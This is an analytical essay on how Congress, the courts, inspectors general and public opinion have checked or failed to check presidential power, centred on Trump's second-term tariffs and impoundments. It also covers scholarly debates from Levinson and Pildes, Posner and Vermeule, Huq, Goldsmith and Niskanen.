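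Congress can vote to end an emergency. On October 30, 2025, four Republican senators (Rand Paul, Lisa Murkowski, Collins and Mitch McConnell) voted with all 47 Democrats to end the emergency behind the worldwide tariffs. Two of the Republicans who voted no had tried to limit the president's power over trade when Joe Biden was in office. Jerry Moran in 2021 and Mike Lee in 2023 introduced a bill requiring Congress to approve any new trade barrier a president proposed.

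The bill's point was that a president should not impose even good tariffs alone, and Lee and Moran had a chance to insist on that even if they thought these tariffs were good policy. *Separation of Powers?* (2021), an essay in The Constitutionalist, borrows the term "situational constitutionalists" for legislators whose view of presidential power depends on who is president.

House leaders had adopted a rule that kept such resolutions off the floor. When it lapsed in February 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson tried to extend it until August, but three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat the extension. The next day, February 11, the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. Six Republicans voted for the resolution and one Democrat voted against it. While the vote was still open, Trump threatened Republicans who opposed his tariffs (Desrochers and Hill 2026).

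The defectors fit the inequality in the first section, where a checker acts when the chance of success times the gain is larger than what the checker would lose by acting. Two of the six, Don Bacon and Dan Newhouse, had already announced that they would not run again, as had McConnell in the Senate. Threats to end their careers therefore gave the president little hold over them.

The vote had no legal effect. The Senate had passed a similar measure the year before but still had to take up the House's version, and Trump was certain to veto it (The Washington Times, 2026). Overriding the veto would have taken 287 of the 430 votes cast in the House, 68 more than the resolution got. Congress had not ended the emergency tariffs when the Supreme Court struck them down later that month.

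### Parties in place of branches

Madison expected a senator to defend the Senate because his own standing depended on it. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that political parties broke this link almost as soon as the government began work. Voters mostly judge members of Congress by party, and the president defines what his party stands for. When he fails, his allies in Congress lose seats and his opponents gain, so his allies protect him and his opponents investigate him. The motive Madison wanted comes from party rivalry, and it works as a check only when different parties hold the two branches.

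NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* quotes the article as saying that the truth "is closer to the opposite" of the familiar story of ambition checking ambition. Levinson and Pildes extended the argument to the courts. Judges usually uphold what a president does with the approval or silence of Congress, and under unified government Congress tends to give one or the other, so courts are weakest when people need them most. One remedy they proposed was to give the minority party in Congress oversight tools it could use without the majority's permission.

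The legal scholar Cass Sunstein praised the article but thought it overstated the case in places. He mentioned Arlen Specter, a Republican committee chairman who was then trying, without much success, to protect Congress's powers against a Republican president.

*There is no separation of powers without divided government* (Drutman, 2018) supports the theory with a list of major confrontations: Watergate, the Church Committee's 1975 inquiry into domestic spying, and the Iran-Contra hearings on secret arms sales. Each took place when Democrats controlled at least one house and a Republican was president. But government was divided in 16 of the 20 years from 1969 through 1988, so three events placed at random in those years would all have fallen under divided government about half the time. The list is therefore weak evidence, and it also leaves out investigations under unified government.

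In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the Yale political scientist David Mayhew counted the congressional investigations of the executive between 1946 and 1990 that made the front page of the *New York Times* on at least twenty days. He found 31, and they were about as common under unified government, when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, as under divided government. Under unified government, Democrats exposed corruption in Harry Truman's tax bureau, and Joseph McCarthy, a Republican, investigated Dwight Eisenhower's army. In 1966 the Democratic chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held televised hearings against Lyndon Johnson's war in Vietnam. Mayhew also found that Congress passed major laws at nearly the same rate under unified and divided government.

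Kriner and Eric Schickler returned to the question in *Investigating the President* (2016) with a much larger data set, covering nearly 13,000 days of investigative hearings from 1898 to 2014. They found that divided government substantially increases investigation in the House, especially when the parties are polarized, but makes much less difference in the Senate.

The two results can be reconciled. Mayhew counted rare, high-profile events in a period when both parties were loose coalitions, and a Southern Democrat might agree with Republicans more often than with his own president. Kriner and Schickler counted ordinary hearing days over a longer span that includes the recent decades of disciplined parties. Levinson and Pildes's argument therefore fits some periods better than others, and the Republicans who voted against Nixon's impoundments served when party explained less of how members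 of Congress behaved.

Party control also doesn't fully explain whether Congress defends its powers. Elinson, a legal scholar, argues that Congress has not defended them in any sustained way even when an opposing party runs it, because parties disagree internally. He looked at the impeachments of Bill Clinton and Trump, and at attempts to reform immigration, health care and Social Security. A 2020 post on the legal blog Balkinization gives an example from 2019, when divisions among House Democrats delayed the inquiry that led to Trump's first impeachment and narrowed the charges. An opposition party also wants to damage the current president more than it wants to weaken the presidency, which it hopes to win.

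Unified government alone also cannot explain why Congress did so little in 2025. Republicans held both houses in 2017 too, and that Congress imposed sanctions on Russia and limited Trump's ability to lift them. Democratic Congresses resisted Clinton's plan to let gay soldiers serve openly and Barack Obama's plan to close the prison at Guantánamo Bay. Kriner attributes the difference to Trump's hold on Republican voters. In 2024 Trump carried all but three of the districts that elected House Republicans. Members who cross him can expect a well-funded primary opponent, and this risk mattered more to them than polls showing that most of the public opposed the freezes.

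### Did Congress lack the means?

A rival explanation is that Republican loyalty matters less than the rules. Various laws give a president extra powers once he declares a national emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 set rules for these declarations and let Congress end an emergency by a resolution that needed only a simple majority in each house and did not go to the president.

The Supreme Court closed off this method in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The attorney general had let Jagdish Chadha, a former student who had overstayed his visa, remain in the country, but the House voted on its own to deport him. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. The ruling made similar provisions in dozens of laws unenforceable. In 1985 Congress amended the emergencies law to comply,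 so a president can now veto a resolution ending an emergency he declared.

Before *Chadha*, with every member voting, 218 representatives and 51 senators could end an emergency the president had declared. Now it takes 290 and 67, unless he agrees to end it. He can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators, even if the other 66 and the entire House oppose him. Congress had given him the power on the understanding that it could take it back by majority vote, and it lost that right while he kept the power.

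This explains a good deal about tariffs. Even a Republican who disliked them could reason that a vote against the president would change nothing and might lose him his seat. In the inequality, the two-thirds rule pushes the chance of success close to zero. Some of what looks like a lack of motive may therefore be a rational response to a lack of means, and counting votes cannot fully separate the two.

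The need for a two-thirds majority explains much less about impoundment, because the 1974 Act requires the president to spend the money unless Congress agrees otherwise. Congress is weak in practice because officials who answer to the president control the payments, and lawsuits to make them pay are slow. A new law against pocket rescissions would also face a veto. Congress could attach one to a spending bill that the president needs, but such a bill normally takes 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. Either house can also refuse, by simple majority, to pass what he wants until he releases the money.

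Hearings require even less, since a committee can question Vought about the frozen money without passing anything. Kriner and Schickler regard investigations as an effective check for this reason. They found that hearings lower a president's approval rating and can change policy without a bill for him to veto. Yet Kriner found almost no formal response to the impoundments through the end of 2025, either on the floor or in hearings. Congress could still hold hearings after *Chadha*, so their near absence is the best evidence that Republicans lacked a motive as well as the means to respond.

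### The border wall vote of 2019

An episode in Trump's first term illustrates both explanations. Congress refused him most of the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, and after a long government shutdown he gave in and signed its budget. He then declared a national emergency and took the money from other accounts. This was a very plain challenge to the spending power, since Congress had just considered the request and turned it down.

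The Democratic House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, with 13 Republicans in favor. The Republican Senate agreed, 59 to 41, with 12 Republicans in favor. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding the veto.

Under the rule that Congress wrote in 1976, the Senate's vote would have ended the emergency. *Chadha* raised the number of Republican senators that Democrats needed from 4 to 20, and 12 joined them. The two-thirds requirement decided the outcome, but it was an obstacle only because party loyalty led 41 of the 53 Republican senators to side with the president against their own institution. If they had voted as Republicans did in June 1974, the resolution would have reached two-thirds with votes to spare.

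Twelve Republican senators voted against Trump's border wall emergency in 2019, and four voted against his tariff emergency in October 2025, when the sums were far larger. *Chadha* cannot account for the drop, because the legal threshold was the same both times. Some of the drop may come from the subject, since the wall money reversed a decision Congress had just made and the tariffs did not. Some comes from turnover, as several of the twelve had left the Senate. Kriner's explanation, that defying Trump had become riskier for a Republican, fits both the drop and the retirements among those who still defied him.

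### What to expect from January 2027

The November 2026 elections will change which party controls Congress, but not its legal powers. Democrats won 258 of the 435 House seats (Singh 2026, *A Third Impeachment?*) and will have at least 54 of the 100 senators (Washington Policy Review 2026, *So, About That Election*). They will control both houses from January 2027, but will be 32 seats short of two-thirds in the House and up to 13 short in the Senate.

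If members of Congress check the president for partisan reasons, as Levinson and Pildes argue, the change should be abrupt. The same committees, with the same staff and subpoena power, should start summoning officials about the frozen money within weeks. The Senate should reject more of Trump's nominees, and the House should attach conditions to its spending bills that force him to release funds. If Mayhew's pattern still held, the number of major investigations would hardly change. Most observers expect it to change, and CBS News' *What Trump's final 2 years in office will look like* (2026) predicts investigations and a struggle over nominees.

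If the two-thirds rule is the real obstacle, Trump should keep winning whenever Congress has to pass something over his objection. Both houses should pass resolutions against his emergencies, but he should veto them and Congress should fail to override him. The House could impeach him by a simple majority, but the Senate could not convict him without the votes of at least 11 Republicans. Elinson's argument complicates this, because Democrats took Senate seats in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina, and the winners may not want the same fights as colleagues from safe states.

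The two explanations differ most clearly over impoundment, where the opposition will have a motive to resist and can apply pressure without a supermajority. The administration says that even a vote of disapproval would not stop a pocket rescission. If Congress uses its control of new spending to prevent a third pocket rescission before the fiscal year ends on September 30, 2027, then it mainly lacked the will in 2025 and 2026. If Democrats try and the money expires anyway, Congress's power of the purse is weaker in practice than the 1974 Act assumed.

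## Emergency government since 2001: do legal checks still bind presidents?

Congress's weak response to Trump's impoundments fits the argument of *The Executive Unbound* (2010), by the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, that neither statutes nor the separation of powers puts major limits on a modern president, even in ordinary times. They thought that elections, public opinion and his need for credibility still hold him back, and that Americans worried too much about tyranny.

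On this account, Congress and the courts have lost most of their means to resist a president and much of their motive, and voters check the president instead.

### Why crises move power to the president

Posner and Vermeule (2007), in *The Credible Executive*, start their argument from the strengths and weaknesses of each branch. Like Hamilton, they credit the executive with speed, decisiveness, force and secrecy, and they add that these matter most in an emergency. Congress has a crowded agenda and learns about threats largely from the executive. Courts usually hear a case long after the event.

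*Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (Huq 2012), a long and critical review of the book, sets out the next steps in the argument. Congress rarely foresees a crisis, so it has to grant new powers after one begins. It grants them in broad terms because nobody yet knows what the executive will need. On September 14, 2001, three days after the terrorist attacks, Congress authorized the president to use force against whoever he determined was responsible. It named no country and set no end date.

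In September 2008, with banks failing, the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy their bad assets. The House rejected the plan, then passed a revised version four days later. Posner and Vermeule granted that Congress had "pushed back somewhat", but thought events and the executive's proposals had driven the outcome.

Judges defer for similar reasons, and because they doubt the public would let them overrule a president in a crisis. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Supreme Court gave prisoners at Guantánamo Bay the right to challenge their detention in federal court. Posner and Vermeule found that court orders accounted for less than 4 percent of releases from the camp. In an interview with Stern (2011), Vermeule said that people who read about such a ruling don't notice how little judges did afterwards.

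Finally, Posner and Vermeule extend the argument to ordinary times. They think presidents easily found ways around several laws that Congress passed in the 1970s to restrain them, including the War Powers Resolution and the National Emergencies Act. The laws that let courts review government agencies contain so many exceptions and flexible standards that an agency can usually justify what it wants to do. Vermeule told Stern that executive power, like the stock market, goes up and down from year to year but rises in the long run.

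Many people who dislike this conclusion accept much of the description. Koh (2025), in *Concentration of Power in the Executive*, draws on five decades of work for four presidents. He observes that a president can now send troops abroad far more easily than he can get the Senate's consent to a treaty, and that he can use special forces, cyberweapons and AI with almost no oversight from Congress. Officials who can act quickly come to prefer to ask for forgiveness afterwards rather than permission first. Koh also notes that presidents often act alone out of weakness, because they doubt that Congress would back them. Truman did so when he seized the steel mills in 1952, during an unpopular war.

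### How a president earns trust

If law does so little, something else must explain why presidents hold back. Posner and Vermeule begin with the case of an honest president who knows of a real threat that the public cannot see. A dishonest president would describe the same threat in the same words. Voters who cannot tell the two apart will withhold powers they would gladly give the honest one.

The honest president can get around this by doing something that would cost a dishonest one too much. Let *T* be the value to a president of having the public trust him. A signal works when

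cost to an honest president < *T* < cost to a dishonest president

Suppose voters' trust is worth 8 to a president who is considering giving a leading member of the other party a senior post with access to secrets. An honest president loses 3 by making the appointment, because he has to share some decisions. A dishonest one loses the same 3 and can expect to lose another 10 when his new colleague exposes him. Only the honest president makes the appointment, so voters can trust whoever makes it. But if the dishonest president would lose only 4 from exposure, because nobody would act on it, he loses 7 in total and makes the appointment too, so voters learn nothing from it. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the signal depends on somebody being able to punish what the insider reveals.

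Posner and Vermeule's historical examples follow this pattern. Franklin Roosevelt put two Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, in charge of the War and Navy departments, where they would have known if his war strategy departed too far from the public interest. Truman needed Americans to pay for rebuilding Europe and to join a permanent military alliance, but the Soviet Union had not attacked American troops and most people could not judge the threat. He worked closely with Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator and former isolationist, whose support made his warnings about the Soviet threat more believable.

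They list other signals. A president can set up independent commissions, adopt policies that his own party dislikes, seek allies' approval before using force, open up his decision-making, or accept liability for abuses. All of these reduce his control. Truman, for example, had less freedom to act once he depended on Republican support.

### Is the fear of tyranny overdone?

Posner and Vermeule call the fear of dictatorship "tyrannophobia". The Nation's *Eric Posner's Democracy for the Few* explains the idea as a warning that people can fear concentrated power so much that avoiding it does them more harm than the power would. In *Tyrannophobia* (2009), Posner and Vermeule argue that the United States has never had a dictatorship or come close to one. They find it implausible that the fear prevented one, and they say it has blocked reforms the country needs.

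They are also confident because a wealthy, educated public watches the president closely, and he cannot achieve much once most people think he is lying. Vermeule told Stern that modern presidents are "slaves to opinion polls". On the publisher's blog, Vermeule described the Constitution he expected by 2020 as a "plebiscitary, president-centered electoral democracy", with Congress and the courts mostly complaining from the sidelines.

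The absence of dictators in American history doesn't show that fear of tyranny was unnecessary, because that fear may have shaped the institutions that prevented dictatorship. Posner and Vermeule reply that other explanations have better evidence, but the United States has had wealth, education, old institutions and suspicion of rulers all at once, so its history alone can't separate their effects.

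### What the critics deny

Huq rejects both halves of the thesis, that law barely constrains presidents and that politics can constrain them instead. He starts with the 2008 financial crisis. On September 25, after a White House meeting broke up in disarray, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee before House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and begged Congress to act. He needed money that only Congress could provide, even in a crisis where the executive would be most expected to govern alone. The subject was highly technical, the danger seemed immediate, and few legislators understood the financial products involved.

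Huq's other examples also concern money. Congress attached conditions to spending bills that stopped Barack Obama from emptying Guantánamo. In the 2011 dispute over the federal debt limit, Obama said it would be easier if he could act "entirely on my own", but kept negotiating.

Two older statutes support this control. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act of 1849 makes the executive hand over its income to the Treasury, so it cannot build up a private budget. The Anti-Deficiency Act of 1870 forbids agencies to commit money that Congress has not appropriated. Huq thought both had worked, but that the 1974 Act on impoundment had a more mixed record.

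The Anti-Deficiency Act now looks like a weaker check on presidents. In 2025 the administration offered to pay tens of thousands of federal workers to leave, with payments continuing beyond the period that existing appropriations covered. Kriner judges that this probably broke the Act.

Huq also finds four faults in the theory of signals:

- It works best when it is least needed, since a bad president has no reason to restrain himself and may simply take what he can before voters remove him.
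- A president who faces no legal limits has little use for trust. He needs people to believe him only if he must ask somebody for money or authority, so the theory relies on the legal checks that the book dismisses.
- Trust earned by giving up power in one area can pay for an abuse in another. A president might give way on diplomatic recognition today and use the credit tomorrow to send terrorism suspects to countries that torture.
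- Some of the worst abuses were popular. Congress approved both the removal of the Cherokee from Georgia and the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War.

Huq concludes that law and politics limit presidents together and that neither does it well alone. In 2003, for example, large crowds protested against the Iraq war but had no institution through which to stop it.

Posner and Vermeule assume that presidents obey the law only when it benefits them. In *How Much Does Law Constrain the President?*, Richard Pildes (2012) accepts that assumption for the sake of argument but denies that it leads to their conclusion. He argues that the public expects presidents to obey the law, so a president who openly breaks it loses some of the trust that Posner and Vermeule say he needs. Obeying the law can itself signal that a president is trustworthy, so a calculating president will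 comply far more often than they suggest. Pildes also thinks their evidence is thin and omits contrary cases.

This reply works only if the voters a president cares about want him to obey the law even when they like what he is doing, and Trump's second term is a hard test of that condition.

Jack Goldsmith argues in *Obama* that Congress, the courts and the press pushed back harder after 2001 than in any earlier American war. He disputes the account of Posner and Vermeule, who had called the legally constrained executive a "historical curiosity" in military and security matters. Goldsmith worked as a lawyer in George W. Bush's Defense and Justice departments, and later interviewed dozens of officials, judges, journalists and activists for his book *Power and Constraint* (2012).

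He also describes new kinds of checks on the president. Government lawyers reviewed individual military decisions, and an investigator inside the CIA found abuses in its interrogation program and helped change those practices before the public knew about them. Republican senators worked with generals to limit how Bush could detain and interrogate prisoners. Outside the government, human rights groups filed lawsuits and passed information to journalists.

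Goldsmith argues that Obama kept most of Bush's counterterrorism policies, after campaigning against them, because by 2009 the other branches had "vetted, altered, and blessed" nearly all of them. Obama therefore inherited a version that had wide legal and political support. Posner and Vermeule could read the same continuity as a sign that the presidency keeps whatever power it gains. But Goldsmith can point to policies that changed under Bush, and to Obama's failure to close Guantánamo or try the planner of the 2001 attacks in a civilian court, which is hard to explain if Congress has little influence. Goldsmith does not claim that the resulting policies were the best ones, and he accepts that the checks slowed the government and harmfully exposed some secrets.

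Mortenson (2014), in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive*, supports Goldsmith and argues that law matters to officials whom no court can force to obey because enough people in power care about legality, in the same way that they care about policy. This makes the check real but fragile. He warns that if law works because people believe it does, scholars who keep insisting that it doesn't may help make their claim true.

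### The courts in 2025 and 2026

Trump's second term has produced more of these conflicts, faster, than any recent presidency. According to Farrier's *Trump 47 and the Judicial Burdens of Presidential Unilateralism* (2026), Trump issued 225 executive orders and declared 10 new national emergencies in 2025, and his actions led to about 600 legal challenges. About 30 percent of district court decisions went against the administration or halted its actions while the case continued.

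The administration took some of its losses straight to the Supreme Court through emergency applications, which are requests to suspend a lower court's order until the case is over. Earlier administrations filed few of them.

| President | Emergency applications | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 5 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Barack Obama | 3 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Donald Trump, first term | 41 | 4 | 10 |
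| Joe Biden | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Donald Trump, 2025 | 32 | 1 | 32 |

By late December 2025, the Court had decided at least partly for the administration in 23 of the 32 applications and had denied five. Some of the others were pending or withdrawn. The administration got at least a partial win in more than four out of five of the applications the justices ruled on.

These figures fit the claim that courts defer, but they don't measure how often the administration wins in general, because it chose which losses to take to the Court and did not take most of them. The rulings are also provisional, so the justices may still rule the other way at the end of a case.

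But a provisional ruling can settle the matter in practice. The Court let the administration go ahead with mass layoffs at the Department of Education, in a one-paragraph order that gave no reasons. It also let Trump keep members of independent boards out of their jobs while they sued. By the time such a case ends, the staff have found other work and the agency has stopped doing its old job. The executive's speed matters more here than its legal powers, because the executive can make changes that a later judgment can't easily reverse.

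Courts did better when a policy needed other people to carry it out. On his first day Trump ordered officials to deny citizenship to children born in the United States if their parents were there illegally or temporarily. Judges blocked the order nationwide. The Supreme Court then ruled that district judges probably lack the power to block a policy for everyone, but it pointed to class actions as an alternative. Within weeks a judge in New Hampshire certified one. Five federal courts had blocked the order by October 2025, and it had not taken effect.

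Judges' loyalties matter too, and permanent tenure may not have weakened them as much as Madison hoped. Farrier cites a study by Rebecca Brown and Lee Epstein, which found that the current justices are unusually loyal in high-stakes cases to the president who appointed them. Lower-court judges have behaved differently, at least over immigration. By the end of November 2025, at least 225 judges, including 35 Trump appointees, had ruled in more than 700 cases that the administration was denying detained immigrants a fair chance to seek release.

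The Supreme Court has also ruled against Trump on matters he cared about. In December 2025 it voted 6 to 3 against letting him deploy the National Guard in Illinois, because the government had not identified a law that allowed soldiers to enforce the law there. It also kept Lisa Cook on the board of the Federal Reserve while she fought her dismissal.

The most important defeat came in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, which concerned the emergency tariffs that Congress had failed to stop. The Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs in the spring of 2025, and an appeals court agreed by 7 to 4 in August, but both rulings stayed on hold while the government appealed. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, by 6 to 3, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that when Congress delegates its tariff powers, it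 does so "in explicit terms and subject to strict limits". At least three of the six justices in the majority were Republican appointees.

Trump announced new tariffs the same day, under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Posner and Vermeule could fairly cite this in their favor, since a president who loses one power can turn to another, and Trump had already collected the illegal tariffs for about a year. But section 122 gave him much less power. It caps tariffs at 15 percent and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them, while Trump had claimed that the emergency law let him set any rate for any length of time. Other trade laws have no such time limit, but they require investigations that the emergency law had let him skip. So Trump could still impose tariffs after the ruling, but only under conditions that Congress had written.

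The case also shows that the courts depend on Congress. In the steel case of 1952, the Court ruled against Truman because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power he claimed. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president is strongest with Congress behind him and weakest when he defies it. In between is a "zone of twilight", where Congress's inaction may invite the president to act. Farrier places many of Trump's actions there, and argues that no number of lawsuits can make members of Congress defend their own powers. Other actions may never reach a judge, such as the strikes on Iran and the January 2026 capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

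### The checkers inside the executive

Goldsmith's account relied heavily on lawyers and inspectors who work for the executive, and these checks have fared worst. Madison warned of this weakness when he said that each department needs a will of its own. An inspector general can read secret files and question officials more easily than any outsider, but he works in the president's branch.

Early in his second term, Trump fired 17 inspectors general without the notice and reasons the law requires. Goldsmith's *The President's Favorite Decision* (Executive Functions, 2025) links the firings to *Trump v. United States*, the 2024 ruling that gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution. The Court described the president's control over law enforcement and his power to fire officials in very wide terms. Trump's lawyers have used that language to argue that officials have no authority of their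 own that Congress can protect from him. Goldsmith thinks they read too much into the ruling.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel normally reviews executive orders for legality before a president signs them. Clarke and Epps, in *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism*, say that the second Trump administration appears to have sidestepped this review. An internal lawyer can stop an illegal plan earlier than any court, but only if the president asks for advice and does not dismiss people for giving it. Goldsmith may have accurately described how these checks worked under Bush and Obama but overestimated how well they would survive a president determined to remove them.

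### Did unpopularity restrain Trump?

If law constrains presidents only weakly, Posner and Vermeule's argument depends on public opinion constraining them strongly. Kriner compared polls on the executive actions of recent presidents. Biden's median action had the support of 65 percent of Americans, and all but one of his polled actions had more supporters than opponents. The median action of Trump's second term had the support of less than 40 percent. Only three of that term's polled actions had more supporters than opponents: the ban on transgender women in women's sports, the recognition of only two genders in government records, and steps to expand oil and gas production.

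Posner and Vermeule had expected public opinion to prevent at least the most extreme abuses. Posner told Huq that by "abuse" they meant a departure from what the median voter wants, not a violation of constitutional rights. By that definition, most of the Trump actions that pollsters asked about were abuses. The public noticed, and almost 60 percent opposed the freezes on federal money. When questions mentioned that Congress had authorized the spending, opponents outnumbered supporters by 30 points.

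Kriner's figures cover only actions that pollsters asked about, which are probably more controversial than the rest of the 225 orders. They also cannot show what Trump would have done if he had been more popular. The pattern is particular to Trump, since the actions of Bush and Obama generally had majority support, as the theory predicts. Public opinion may therefore restrain presidents who want broad approval.

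Kriner argues that Trump will take unpopular steps as long as they please his core supporters, or at least don't alienate them. Those supporters also vote in the primaries that Republican members of Congress fear. So in 2025 public opinion constrained the legislators who might have opposed him, not Trump himself. The Constitution also bars him from a third term. Posner and Vermeule think that second-term presidents still care about their place in history, but a president can expect historians to reward boldness.

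Trump has also done without most of the signals that are supposed to earn trust. The theory recommends creating independent boards, but he removed members of such boards and dismissed the inspectors who could have vouched for him. He lost little authority, contrary to the theory, because Congress had already delegated the powers he wanted. The Brennan Center for Justice counts up to 150 statutory powers that a president can use by declaring an emergency. Huq predicted this in his second objection, since a president who doesn't need to ask for new powers doesn't need people to trust him with them.

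Elections are the remaining political check. The prospect of defeat did not deter the administration from again withholding appropriated money in September 2026, less than six weeks before the midterm elections. Republicans then lost both houses of Congress. A president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters had other complaints, so nobody can say how much of the loss was a judgment on how Trump used his powers.

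Still, it is the strongest evidence so far that voters can punish an unpopular president, and it came 21 months after the first funding freeze. They did so by giving the opposition the power to issue subpoenas, block nominees and control spending bills, which are the legal powers that Posner and Vermeule thought no longer mattered much.

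## Congress's own experts and the executive's advantage in information

Subpoenas and spending bills are of little help to a legislature that does not know when to use them, and the officials who run a program usually know far more than Congress about what it does and what it costs. Congress has tried to narrow this gap for more than a century, mainly by hiring its own experts.

### What hidden costs do to a budget

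The economist William Niskanen developed the best-known model of the gap. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) assumed that the head of a government agency wants the largest possible budget, because salary, reputation, power and patronage all grow with it, and that the agency is the only seller of its service. In his fuller 1971 book version, only the agency knows what the service costs.

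Suppose, with invented numbers, that *Q* units of the service are worth 100*Q* − *Q*² to the legislature and cost 60*Q*. Each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so a legislature that knows the cost buys until the next unit is worth only its cost of 60. It buys 20 units, which are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, and keeps the surplus of 400.

An agency that alone knows the cost can make an all-or-nothing request for 40 units at a total price of 2,400. The legislature values those units at exactly 2,400, so it has no reason to refuse, but it ends up no better off than if it had bought nothing. An auditor looking for padding would find none, because each unit did cost 60. The waste is in the last 20 units, each of which cost more than it was worth.

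The agency's budget contains padding when the service is cheap to produce. If each unit costs only 40, the agency asks for 50 units and gets 2,500. Producing them takes only 2,000, so it can spend the other 500 on staff it does not need. Niskanen warned analysts to expect no help from such an agency, which has "no incentive to either know or reveal" its lowest possible costs.

The main criticism is that legislatures do not have to accept all-or-nothing requests. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, pointed out that the legislature makes the final decision and chooses how to question the agency. In their model, the agency quotes a price per unit and the legislature decides how many units to buy, as a congressional committee did when it compared ground-attack aircraft by price per plane.

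| True cost per unit | How they settle the budget | Units | Budget | Legislature's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Legislature knows the cost | 20 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 60 | Agency makes an all-or-nothing request | 40 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 60 | Agency quotes a price, legislature picks the quantity | 20 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 40 | Legislature knows the cost | 30 | 1,200 | 900 |
| 40 | Agency makes an all-or-nothing request | 50 | 2,500 | 0 |
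| 40 | Agency quotes a price, legislature picks the quantity | 25 | 1,250 | 625 |

When the true cost is 60, the agency's best choice is to quote it, because a higher price would reduce orders so much that its budget would shrink. When the true cost is 40, the agency gains by quoting 50, but the legislature still keeps most of the surplus. A committee can do better still by hiding how much it wants the service and making the agency first state what it could deliver at each price. The agency then does best to answer honestly, because it does not know the committee's limit.

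So controlling the agenda lets the legislature recover much of what it loses through ignorance. It can also audit, and in the first example an audit that reveals the true cost is worth up to 400.

Niskanen answered that legislatures leave each agency to a committee whose members want its service more than their colleagues do. A farm committee, for instance, may gladly put an inflated farm budget to the full house for a yes-or-no vote. If so, however, the legislature loses its surplus because the committees meant to check the agency side with it, and Miller and Moe concluded that the legislature deserves most of the blame. They also noted that the appropriations committees, which control the money, had a reputation for frugality.

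### Handing decisions to people who know more

Besides setting budgets, Congress must choose how much detail to put into a law and how much to leave to officials. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, compared this to a company's choice between making a part and buying it. Writing a detailed law takes time and expertise that legislators lack. Leaving the details to officials avoids the need for both, but the officials may use their freedom for purposes that Congress dislikes. Legislators should therefore delegate more when a subject is hard to understand and when the executive shares their goals.

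Airline safety meets both conditions. It is highly technical, everyone wants fewer crashes, and politicians get little credit for safe flights. Taxes are technical too, but members of Congress can win votes and support by writing tax breaks themselves. None of the 71 major provisions in the 1954 tax code gave the executive any discretion.

Epstein and O'Halloran tested the idea on 257 major laws from 1947 to 1992. They scored how much discretion each law gave the executive by taking the share of its provisions that delegated authority, then reducing it according to how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law imposed, such as spending limits, public hearings and expiry dates. For example, if 12 of a law's 40 provisions delegate authority, the share is 30 percent, and if the law uses 7 of the 14 constraints, its score is half that, or 15 percent. The average score was 18 percent. It was about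 4 points lower under divided government, a difference of about a fifth.

The evidence on conflict of interest is better than the evidence on knowledge. Epstein and O'Halloran measured a subject's complexity mostly by the number of hearings its committee held, and found more delegation where hearings were frequent. But a committee that holds many hearings may also know a lot about the subject. LegBranch's *To delegate or not to delegate* describes a more direct comparison, in which committees with more staff per member were less likely to add language giving the executive discretion and more likely to add specific instructions.

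The score also treats every provision equally, so a minor permission counts as much as a sweeping one. Constraints can also disappear while the delegation stays in force. About 13 percent of the laws let Congress cancel an agency's decision without the president's signature, a power that the Supreme Court struck down in *Chadha*.

*Separation of Powers and the Budget Process* (Grossman and Helpman, 2006) models the same trade-off for spending. The legislature writes the budget before anyone knows which projects will be worthwhile. It can cap total spending and earmark sums for particular groups. The executive then learns how useful each project is and makes the spending decisions the law leaves open. If the two branches serve the same groups, the legislature does best to impose no limits that would constrain the executive, because the executive will use its better knowledge as the legislature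 would wish.

Suppose instead that the legislature's majority represents 40 of 100 equal districts and the president answers to 80, including those 40. Everyone pays the same tax. The majority counts only 40 cents of each dollar as a cost to its own voters, while the president counts 80 cents. He will therefore spend less on the majority's districts than it wants, and he will also spend money on the 40 other districts he answers to, which the majority does not care about.

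Grossman and Helpman showed that the majority will then set every amount itself if a project is worth less than twice as much in the best circumstances as in the worst. The threshold is two because the president answers to 80 districts and the majority to 40. The president may know that a bridge is useless this year, but the law still requires him to build it. If he answered to only 42 districts, the majority would leave him some choice. Conflicting interests give the legislature a reason to restrain the executive, but the restraint prevents him from using what he knows.

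The model also assumes that the president obeys the budget law. He may instead impound the money, and then a detailed earmark gives the legislature nothing.

### Waiting for complaints

A legislature can also learn about abuses without doing its own research, if the victims complain. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz contrasted two ways to oversee an agency. Legislators can look for problems themselves, like police on patrol, by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. Or they can set up "fire alarms", rules that help citizens and interest groups notice and protest what an agency is doing.

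McCubbins argues in *Abdication or Delegation?* that legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms. They spend no time on problems that nobody minds, and they get credit for fixing those that bother voters. They also don't need to master the technical details, because they only have to judge whether an agency is serving their interests.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 helps such alarms work. An agency that plans a new rule must normally announce it, accept comments and explain its decision. Companies and unions that the rule would hurt therefore have time to call their representatives, and the agency cannot easily surprise Congress with a finished policy that already has organized supporters.

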